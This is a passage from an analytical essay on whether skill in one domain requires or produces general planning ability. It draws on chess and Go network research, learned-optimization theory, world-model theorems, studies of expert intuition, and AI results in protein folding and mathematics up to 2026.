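3. They measured how much less likely the network became to choose the winning move.

Replacing the numbers for the square of the player's *next* move, h4 in this example, had an unusually large effect. In one of the middle layers, the average effect was equivalent to a drop in the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the square of the first move and the altered square, even the most sensitive remaining square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent on average to a drop from 50% to 37%.

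They also found a component that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. A table of numbers controls how much information it passes between each pair of squares. Setting one of these numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the whole network, would lower the winning move's probability from 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other components followed the way knights, bishops and rooks move, and seemed to help work out what a piece could do after moving.

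Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a simple program, to identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers. It was 92% accurate in positions where the network had found a single best line. The replacement tests show that the network uses this information, which a probe alone can't show.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, so the positions were not typical. Many involved a sacrifice, and in 83% the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply landed on a different square. The experiment shows that a network can learn to look ahead, but not that it does so in most positions.

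In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines. He found signs of the player's moves up to the seventh move, counting both sides, which is the player's own fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is weak because the probe's accuracy was low, though higher than on a random network, and he thinks that move is close to the limit. For comparison, people playing four-in-a-row seemed to plan about four to six moves ahead.

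The network's look-ahead also varied a lot with the type of position. The component that carries information back from later moves was very important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but much less so when the opponent moved elsewhere. Cruz never found a large direct effect from a reply on a separate square, although his probes could find information about such replies. This is a little strange, because humans who look ahead think about replies all the time. The opponent's moves may have been too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or the network may handle them in a way that these tests miss.

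Planning also requires comparing several options, and Cruz offers some evidence that the network does this. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play, interfering with the squares in one line often made the network switch to the other. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a newer Leela network's calculations into simpler features, such as "a bishop controls this square", and traces how these lead to each candidate move. The paths for different moves were largely separate and ran in parallel, so this network seems to evaluate many candidates at once rather than one after another, as a human usually does.

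In one example from Lin and colleagues, White could give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave 35.8% to a capture by a pawn that didn't end the game. They traced the error to features that gave too much weight to White's defensive needs, which no longer mattered because the game was about to end. Stockfish would find the checkmate at once, since it only has to try the move and detect that the opponent has no legal reply.

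Such misses are rare. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same network on 20,000 positions with a checkmate in one move, and it solved 99.9% of them. The rate fell to 93% for checkmate in three and 58% for checkmate in five, partly because the network had to get every move in a longer solution right. When it failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time. Miłosz and colleagues also cite experiments on a related network, in which the middle layers often found the winning move but the last layer chose a safer one.

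The most direct evidence that a network can learn to plan without copying a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on the game by reward alone, with no search. It solved more puzzles when they gave it extra steps of computation before it moved. In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar network sometimes walked in circles before a difficult stretch, which gave it more time to compute. They could also predict its later actions from its activations, and change its actions by changing those activations.

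Bush and colleagues reported similar results in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The network appeared to build routes for the boxes forward from their starting squares and backward from the targets, and to revise a route when it ran into a problem. This is very close to planning by the definition used here. The network learned to do it without training on the results of any other system's search.

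So (a) may be true even of programs that run no search, at least for some of their decisions. This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that training on hard problems produces something like search inside the system. The evidence doesn't support his further claim that the same patterns will work on other hard problems. The parts of Leela that researchers have identified follow knights, bishops and rooks across 64 squares, and Leela can only output chess moves. Researchers could test whether these networks contain anything more general by retraining one on Sokoban and comparing how fast it learns with how fast an untrained network does.

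### When the position is unusual

Even within chess, training on one part of the game can make a network worse at the rest. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their network only on puzzles. Its accuracy on a large set of puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points, and it scored only 22% in 1,000 games against the original. Every puzzle has a winning move, but most positions in a real game don't, so a player who always looks for one will often choose badly.

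Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how well a network copes with positions unlike any in its training. They trained a network of the same size as Ruoss and colleagues' to predict Stockfish's best move. First they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same color. Both can happen in real games, when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. They then tested the network on the kinds of position they had removed, and on stranger ones:

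| Positions | Legal moves | Matched Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97% | 30% | 43% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 98% | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Up to 15 knights and four rooks | 90% | 2% | 14% |

The network almost always made legal moves, even though nothing in the program forced it to. It had evidently learned how the pieces move and could apply that on boards it had never seen. Its ability to choose good moves transferred much less well. With 15 knights on the board, it picked one of the ten best moves 14% of the time, which may be little better than chance because there are dozens of legal moves.

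Many first moves are about equally good in a shuffled starting position, so it means little that the network rarely matched Stockfish's top move. It chose one of the top ten 89% of the time, but there are only about 20 legal moves. On puzzles with extra pieces, it did nearly as well as on ordinary ones, fully solving 55% of them compared with 59%. A puzzle usually has one move that is much better than the rest, which may be easier to recognise.

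In full games of Chess960, the network adapted somewhat but was weaker than programs that search, as we would expect if search makes a skill more flexible. A searching program can use the rules to calculate what will happen in a new position, while a network without search has only its learned evaluation of positions. But search has limits too. Mészáros and colleagues also used Horde, a game in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. They couldn't use ordinary Stockfish as an opponent because Black's goal is no longer checkmate. A human chess player can understand the new goal from one sentence and start planning for it.

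### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Search doesn't always correct a program's bad judgement. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a network with the same general kind of search as Leela. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat their program.

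The attacking program won by tricking KataGo into forming a ring of stones. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses all of it at once. A competent human would usually notice the danger. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but the attacker still won most of its games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. The search uses the network to choose which lines to follow and evaluate the resulting positions, so if the network misjudges the ring in all of them, more simulations can repeat the same error.

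People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked on other Go programs. KataGo could still be superhuman in ordinary games, the kind it was trained and rated on. A program can be better than every human in nearly all the positions that strong players reach and still make a beginner's mistake in positions that they avoid.

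The weakness was hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some defences worked against the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular versions of the trick without learning the general idea, which a human can often grasp after losing to it once.

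This may not show that skill without general intelligence is always fragile, because human champions can't be tested the same way. Nobody can play millions of practice games against a person in search of a mistake while keeping that person from learning. Optical illusions suggest that people have stable blind spots too. Humans and KataGo differ more clearly in how they recover from a defeat. A human champion who lost to the ring could study the game that evening, work out what went wrong and prepare for the next match, whereas KataGo needed people to do that for it.

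## Which tasks reward planning over stored responses

Planning is useful in tasks that keep producing situations no stored rule covers well. A Go champion who studies a lost game, for example, is working out a response they hadn't learned through practice. In noughts and crosses, a few simple rules give perfect play, so a player who knows them gains nothing by thinking ahead.

### Storing answers or working them out

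A system can store answers in advance or compute them as needed, but both approaches soon require a lot of storage or computation. The four-in-a-row game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions. A table of the best moves, at one byte per position, would fill 12,000 one-terabyte disks, and chess has far more positions.

Searching every line of play is also impractical. Looking four half-moves ahead in a typical chess position means examining 810,000 lines, and looking ten ahead means examining about 590 trillion. At 500 million positions a second, scoring the final positions of those 590 trillion lines would take about two weeks for a single move. So a chess player has to store patterns that each cover many positions, search selectively, or do both.

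Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a task in which planning takes little computation but storing the responses takes a great deal of memory. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each turn, the first digit drops off and the rest move up one place. The player earns a point whenever the first digit is 1, and can take a small penalty to flip a digit that will reach the front about H turns later. The best policy is roughly to flip that digit whenever it is 0.

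A planner needs only the rule for how the number changes, and the graph of that rule has at most three straight pieces for each action. But a system that stores the right action for each range of numbers needs 2^(H+1) ranges, or about two million when H = 20, because the right action keeps alternating. Dong and colleagues proved that even a policy earning 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H.

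The proof is about networks with a fixed number of layers, and deeper networks can represent far more pieces. The best policy also fits in one sentence if it is written in terms of binary digits. So the memory needed to store answers depends on how a system represents the task, as chess masters' use of chunks also suggests. Dong and colleagues also note the opposite case, where the world is hard to predict but good behaviour is simple. For example, a shopkeeper can give correct change without predicting what the customer will say next.

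### When training produces a planner

Developers seldom decide which method a trained network will use. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training would produce a network that does its own searching. They measure optimisation in bits, each of which halves the remaining candidates. Training can use its bits to tune responses directly, or to build a searcher that adds more bits each time it runs.

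Suppose the task comes in N different versions, each needing a completely different response. The optimisation that each version receives is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training can supply P bits in total. Building the searcher uses f(x) of them, and the remaining P − f(x) must be divided among all N versions of the task. The searcher contributes x bits each time it runs, and it can apply all of them to the version it is solving.

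For example, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of search require 100 of P, so that x can be at most 10. Tuning gives each version 100 bits if there are ten versions, but only one bit if there are 1,000. Search gives each version 10 bits in both cases, so it becomes the better use of P once there are more than 100 versions.

Hubinger and colleagues add an argument about compression. Writing down every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, while a procedure that solves any maze can be short. If training favours short programs, it might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it uses only a single maze.

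They call the formula a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that the versions have nothing in common. Chess positions share a great deal, so a pattern learned in one game helps in thousands of others, and the advantage of search shrinks accordingly. Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might settle on a collection of rules of thumb:

- Developers often spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, which favours doing the work in advance.
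- A limit on how long the network may run penalises search.
- Training improves a network in small steps, and half a search procedure may be no use at all. If so, training may never reach the complete one.

The chess networks look like a mixture, with strong judgement of positions and some look-ahead that depends on the type of position.

Even where the argument for search succeeds, it gives only limited support to claim (b), that the skill uses planning that works in any domain, because a procedure that solves every maze may be unable to plan a budget. In this model, variety within the training task favours search, so a varied but bounded task should produce a planner for that task. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that keeping tasks highly restricted could make learned searchers less likely. They expect tasks that involve people to make them more likely, because people pursue goals, and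 a system that can reason about how people do so could perhaps reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself.

### What an agent with many goals must know

To plan, a system must be able to predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve enough different multi-step goals must have learned such predictions, however its developers trained it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorem, it means specifically a set of estimates of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

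The theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see which state it is in, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A basic goal is to reach certain states immediately, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine basic goals in sequence or as alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer.

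The number of subgoals in the longest string is the goal's depth. The agent must accept any goal up to depth n and succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. With δ = 0.1, it has to do at least 90% as well as possible on every goal. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of each probability, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for depth 10,001. Depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 1,001 must still encode P to within 0.071. Rare events are an exception. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the permitted error is almost five times P, so the agent might not register that the event can happen at all.

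The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a sticking door opens when a robot pushes it. We let the robot choose whether to aim for at most k successes in 100 attempts or more than k, and its first move commits it to that choice. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches when k is about 70, we can infer from its choices alone that the door opens about 70% of the time.

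Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and became more so as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result is the reverse for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices for every one-step goal need not reveal anything about the size of any particular probability, because the same choices can be optimal whether that probability is 0, 1 or anything in between.

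The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would pass the same test, because anyone could recover the probabilities from its entries. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning. But such a table would be absurdly large, so the earlier argument about storage applies here too.

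### An expert with only one goal

The theorem assumes an agent that can already pursue many goals, so it can't show that skill at one goal brings generality. It doesn't apply to Stockfish, which is built to win at chess and can't be given other goals, such as walking its king to a corner and back or losing as slowly as possible. Even if the theorem did apply, it would establish little about (b), because an agent that could achieve any goal on a chessboard would still have a model only of chessboards.

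Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much the perfect pursuit of a single goal does reveal. They imagine an observer who begins with no idea how the environment works and then learns which policy is best for one reward. The observer gains exactly

(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, that comes to about 46 bits. A complete description of the same environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. Forty-six bits is also just what it takes to write down one choice out of five for each of 20 states.

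A system can succeed at one goal without having a full model of even its own small world, let alone the wider one. It may still contain more than can be inferred from its choices. Stockfish, for example, contains the exact rules of chess because its programmers wrote them in.

Later extensions of the theorem mostly support this reading. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumed good average performance instead of success on every goal and found that agents must still learn to predict, but only what their tasks test. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a large class of imperfect agents can't maintain any fixed standard across all goals as the goals get deeper. They suggest expecting accurate knowledge of particular steps instead. For example, an agent that shops online may know exactly how logging in and paying work but be wrong about the rest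 of the website.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. The result is weaker than it sounds, because in the hidden-state version, the best way to achieve the test goals is to place the right bet on the first move and then act at random. The agent may succeed without finding out. Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent might not need to know the underlying world if the goals concerned only what it can observe.

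An older theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, shows that an agent that keeps performing well under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned roughly what causes what. In these results, an agent needs a broad model because it has many goals, deep goals or changing conditions. None of them shows that great skill under fixed conditions requires one.

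### When to trust a stored response

Psychologists have studied the same trade-off in people. Klein had spent much of his career documenting the successes of expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman its failures. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen or what will work, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

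Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues they relied on by questioning them about particular cases. A few of these cues are the opposite of the signs in adults.

Fire commanders combine recognition with a little planning. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix the first. This involves working out consequences, but it is less than full planning because they seldom compared actions. In chess terms, a commander searches one line at a time and relies on experience to make the first line a good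 one.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. The professions he listed as performing well include weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants. Those he listed as performing poorly include psychiatrists, parole officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stock brokers. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts may get a different problem each time and never learn the answer.

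The professions on the poor list also mostly judge people, who are harder to predict than soil or grain, so lack of feedback may not be the whole explanation. A profession's place on the list can also change. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists had a theory they could use to choose cues.

Planning doesn't always work when intuition fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think predicting such events is impossible. This supports Barak and Edelman's doubts about the value of long-range planning.

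Some situations between these extremes are too unusual to recognise but predictable enough to think through. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives the example of a professor who forecast what would happen when Poland switched to a market economy. He had no stock of similar cases, so he reasoned from inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His forecast was fairly accurate, though unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, apparently because the government was slower to close unproductive plants than it had promised. Less expert people named only two of the three factors and couldn't simulate what would happen.

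Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments support the same conclusion. The best forecasters mostly had no special knowledge of the subjects. They broke each question into smaller ones and investigated those, and they were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other forecasters were about events 100 days away. The forecasters didn't have to choose actions, but they did have to predict events, which planning also requires.

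### Five tasks compared

Four features of a task affect how well stored responses work. Closed rules let a system simulate its actions exactly. Good feedback lets it learn effective responses, while novelty makes those responses less useful. A long time horizon multiplies the possible sequences of actions. The ratings below are rough judgements. "Theorem proving" means writing proofs that a computer can check.

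| Task | Closed rules | Feedback | Novelty | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Clear, at the end of each game | High in positions, low in patterns | Dozens of moves |
| Diagnosis | No | Mixed; some doctors never hear the outcome | Usually low, sometimes high | Minutes to weeks |
| Protein structure | Yes, set by physics | Precise, but laboratory work is slow | Moderate; new proteins often resemble known ones | None; one question, one answer |
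| Theorem proving | Yes | Exact for a finished proof, sparse before that | High for open problems | Long chains of steps |
| Running a company | No | Late and ambiguous | High | Years |

Predicting a protein's structure needs no planning in the sense used here, since the system doesn't have to choose a series of actions. Diagnosis is mostly recognition, with some planning in the choice of tests.

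Chess and theorem proving both reward search, and a machine can search in either without knowing anything about the outside world. Theorem proving probably depends more on search, because an open problem may need a combination of steps that nobody has tried. But when a task demands new solutions under fixed rules, success at it is a reason to expect strong planning within that task, not general planning ability.

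No one can list in advance every action open to a person running a company. One decision may involve hiring, prices, law and a competitor's temperament, so a system that did the whole job well would have to plan across many fields. It would also have trouble learning the job by practice, because a chief executive may buy only three or four companies in a career, and it can take years to find out whether each purchase was a mistake.

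## Specialised and general AI in science and mathematics

Predicting protein structure is the only one of the five tasks just compared that needs no planning, and a specialised program has been highly successful at it. In mathematics, by contrast, specialised provers led for a while, but the famous results of 2026 came from general language models and from teams of agents running on them.

### AlphaFold

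AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It first searches databases for related proteins from other species. If the amino acids at positions 30 and 85 touch when the protein folds, a mutation that makes the one at 30 bigger may stop the protein from working unless the one at 85 gets smaller. Across related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A neural network uses such patterns to estimate which parts of the protein are close to each other. It also keeps the estimates consistent, since if A is next to B and B is next to C, then A can't be far from C. AlphaFold then outputs a position for each atom and a confidence score for each part of the protein.

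In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP, a blind test in which the organisers hold back recently measured protein structures. John Jumper and colleagues reported the result in *Nature* in 2021. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant's median error was 2.8 ångströms, although rival teams could use human judgement as well as software.

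AlphaFold doesn't plan. It refines its first prediction by passing it back through the network a few times, but it has no actions to compare, and nothing it does changes the correct structure. So even claim (a), that the skill uses planning inside the task, is false here. Its skill comes from regularities in known proteins, and its accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

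People did the planning for AlphaFold. Biologists spent decades measuring the protein structures it learned from, and they still decide which proteins to study. Yudkowsky placed systems that only analyse data they did not help collect somewhere between mathematics and active science, and AlphaFold is a clear example.

### Two specialised provers

Search helps in finding mathematical proofs. For example, one can prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles by drawing a line from the top corner to the middle of the base, which makes two triangles with matching sides. Someone has to think of drawing that line, but the deduction that follows is routine.

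AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, divides the work between a conventional program and a language model. The program deduces everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model suggests a new point or line and the program tries again, with hundreds of promising suggestions kept under consideration at once. The researchers trained the model without human proofs. They generated random diagrams, used the deduction program to derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to what it depended on. When a proof used a point that didn't appear in the fact itself, the model learned that point as an example of a useful addition.

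AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils. The previous best program solved ten, and the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. Without its language model, AlphaGeometry's deduction program solved 14. As in chess, learned guidance on what to try made the search far more effective.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers more of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A neural network proposes possible next steps, and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's explores the promising ones. A language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof practised proving or disproving. For very hard problems, AlphaProof could generate variations and train on those before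 returning to the original.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. AlphaProof also took up to three days on a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof closely resembles the provers that Ngo and Yudkowsky imagined in 2021. But it wasn't superhuman, and general language models soon overtook it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepMind earned gold at the 2025 Olympiad. Those models worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits.

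### The mathematics of 2026

The first prominent open problem to be resolved was Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. The best arrangement anyone knew gave *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*), where C is a constant. The exponent slowly approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

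In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain grows without limit, but so slowly that *n*^0.014 reaches 10 only when *n* has about 72 digits.

OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company did not train it specifically for mathematics, build a program around it to search through proof strategies, or aim it at this problem. People chose a collection of Erdős problems for it to try, checked the proof, and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI doesn't state how long the model worked.

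The proof uses algebraic number theory to answer a question about geometry. Erdős's arrangement can be described with the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems with more symmetry. Number theorists knew these tools well but hadn't realised that they applied to this problem. Most people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments missed this kind of step without a hint.

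OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes ten more results to an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. People worked with the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. In early October OpenAI released another 372 results from an unreleased model, and *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt.

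Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 on which the model made progress were roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. This matters because a counterexample can sometimes be found by trying many candidates, but a proof about infinitely many cases can't.

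Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which each of *n* variables is true or false, and the task is to find out whether any combination satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, states the hypothesis as the claim that solving these puzzles takes exponential time in the worst case. If the time were 2^(*n*/10), for example, every ten extra variables would double the work. With the new algorithm, the number of extra variables needed to double the work increases as the puzzles get larger.

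Anthropic states in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model produced 14 million tokens, or very roughly ten million words. Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. Claude is a family of general language models, though Anthropic doesn't say whether this one had extra training in mathematics. According to the paper's listing, humans understand "some parts" of it.

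OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced its refutation along with a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is that waves can focus very intensely only for short periods, so at a typical moment they focus much less intensely. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that the key was an auxiliary equation the model constructed. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. These dates do not show how long the model had been working or how specialised its training was. OpenAI then asked outside experts how to release the results, and calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

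In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Each system has a class group that measures this failure. The theorem concerns the elements of that group that give the identity element when five copies are combined. The number of these elements is always a power of five (1, 5, 25 and so on), and its average over a large family of number systems is exactly 2. If this number were always 1 or 5, it would have to be 5 for a quarter of the systems.

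Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reports that the papers credit the arguments to Cogentic, a team of AI agents. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes two such teams, Cogentic and Aletheia2. Both ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and there was one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, and they passed its check. So DeepMind added a specialised organisation of agents to a general model. A week earlier the same system had produced six papers in a day. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that people contributed only the initial prompt to those papers.

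Some results took far more computing power. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the equations of fluid flow, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on closely related questions, publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned of from his group's work. If it had, people's contribution would include finding a direction worth pursuing, which is one of the hardest parts of research.

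Even choosing the question can be a large contribution. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's report that two other models, Sol and Fable, proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Those models could apparently already prove it, but nobody had asked them to.

### Ngo's prover and the shallow mind, five years later

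So far, the developers' accounts fit Ngo's prediction of superhuman mathematics without goals in the wider world. The models received problems and returned proofs, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they pursued anything else. But the prover he imagined might have understood little besides mathematics, while a general-purpose model can also draft a hiring plan. The accounts therefore support his prediction about (c), but they don't test (b) because the successful systems all had broad abilities to begin with.

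Developers now also train their general models to act in complex environments, for example by using computers and writing software. If the models' mathematical ability depended on that training, that would be evidence against Ngo's view, but nobody has shown whether it does.

Like Yudkowsky's shallow mind, the 2026 systems have enormous memories, since they learned from much of the mathematical literature, and they produce some proofs that people don't yet fully understand. But he expected such a prover to need an outer program to direct its search, and OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture without one. It tried and rejected approaches in its own written reasoning, which Dionisopoulos and colleagues call a kind of self-guided search. By the definition used here, that makes (a) true, at least when the model compares where several approaches would lead.

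The thinking behind the unit distance proof looks fairly deep to me, because it carried an idea between two distant fields. One could reply that a system that remembers all of number theory and geometry will find such connections just by trying enough combinations, and a success rate of one in eleven doesn't rule that out. The proofs do show that broad knowledge of mathematics is valuable, but not that knowledge of management is.

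### Chess, the other way round

In April 2026, Dionisopoulos and colleagues knew of no language model that had reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words, although a general system that can prove theorems might be expected to play chess too, since both have closed rules and exact feedback. They named OpenAI's o3 as the best because it had won an exhibition between language models in 2025. Even leading models in that exhibition often made illegal moves or simple blunders. The older GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had an estimated rating of about 1700, but it predicted the next move without reasoning.

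That assessment may be out of date, because it rested on a 2025 exhibition and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The models that did the autumn's mathematics are newer still, and a claim from April is weak evidence of how well they would play.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues also trained a language model with seven billion parameters to play chess, and it beat an open model with about 120 billion on several chess tests. Training on examples that gave only the best move led to the highest scores, but the model's written reasoning then often didn't match the move it chose. Examples that gave a whole line of four to six half-moves worked about as well, and the reasoning stayed consistent with the move. Examples that spelled out an engine's search in sentences made training worse. The researchers think these sentences contained too little information about chess for their length.

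So a general reasoner doesn't automatically play good chess, and telling it how search works is a poor substitute for experience of the game. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that a system good at one hard task needs only small changes to do another. But the chess training used only about 120 million tokens of examples, while the model had originally learned from trillions. He could call that a small change, although the resulting model played far worse than Stockfish. A language model that writes good code can also run a chess engine, much as a person would.

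### Does training on one thing improve others?

Practising chess or memory tasks has rarely improved people's performance on unrelated tasks. Several experiments from 2025 suggest that training on one task helps language models more with unrelated ones, though the evidence has a familiar problem.

Bo Liu and colleagues had a small language model play Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with three cards, against itself. The model's scores improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, though it had practised neither. The researchers noticed that it had picked up habits such as going through cases one at a time and working out expected values, and used them elsewhere. This is a much wider effect than anyone has found from teaching children chess.

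The way a model is trained in mathematics strongly affects its other abilities. Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of the gains in mathematics didn't carry over to other fields. They then trained one model in two ways on the same kind of mathematical problems. The model usually kept or improved its other abilities when it learned by trial and reward, but often lost some of them when it learned by imitating worked solutions.

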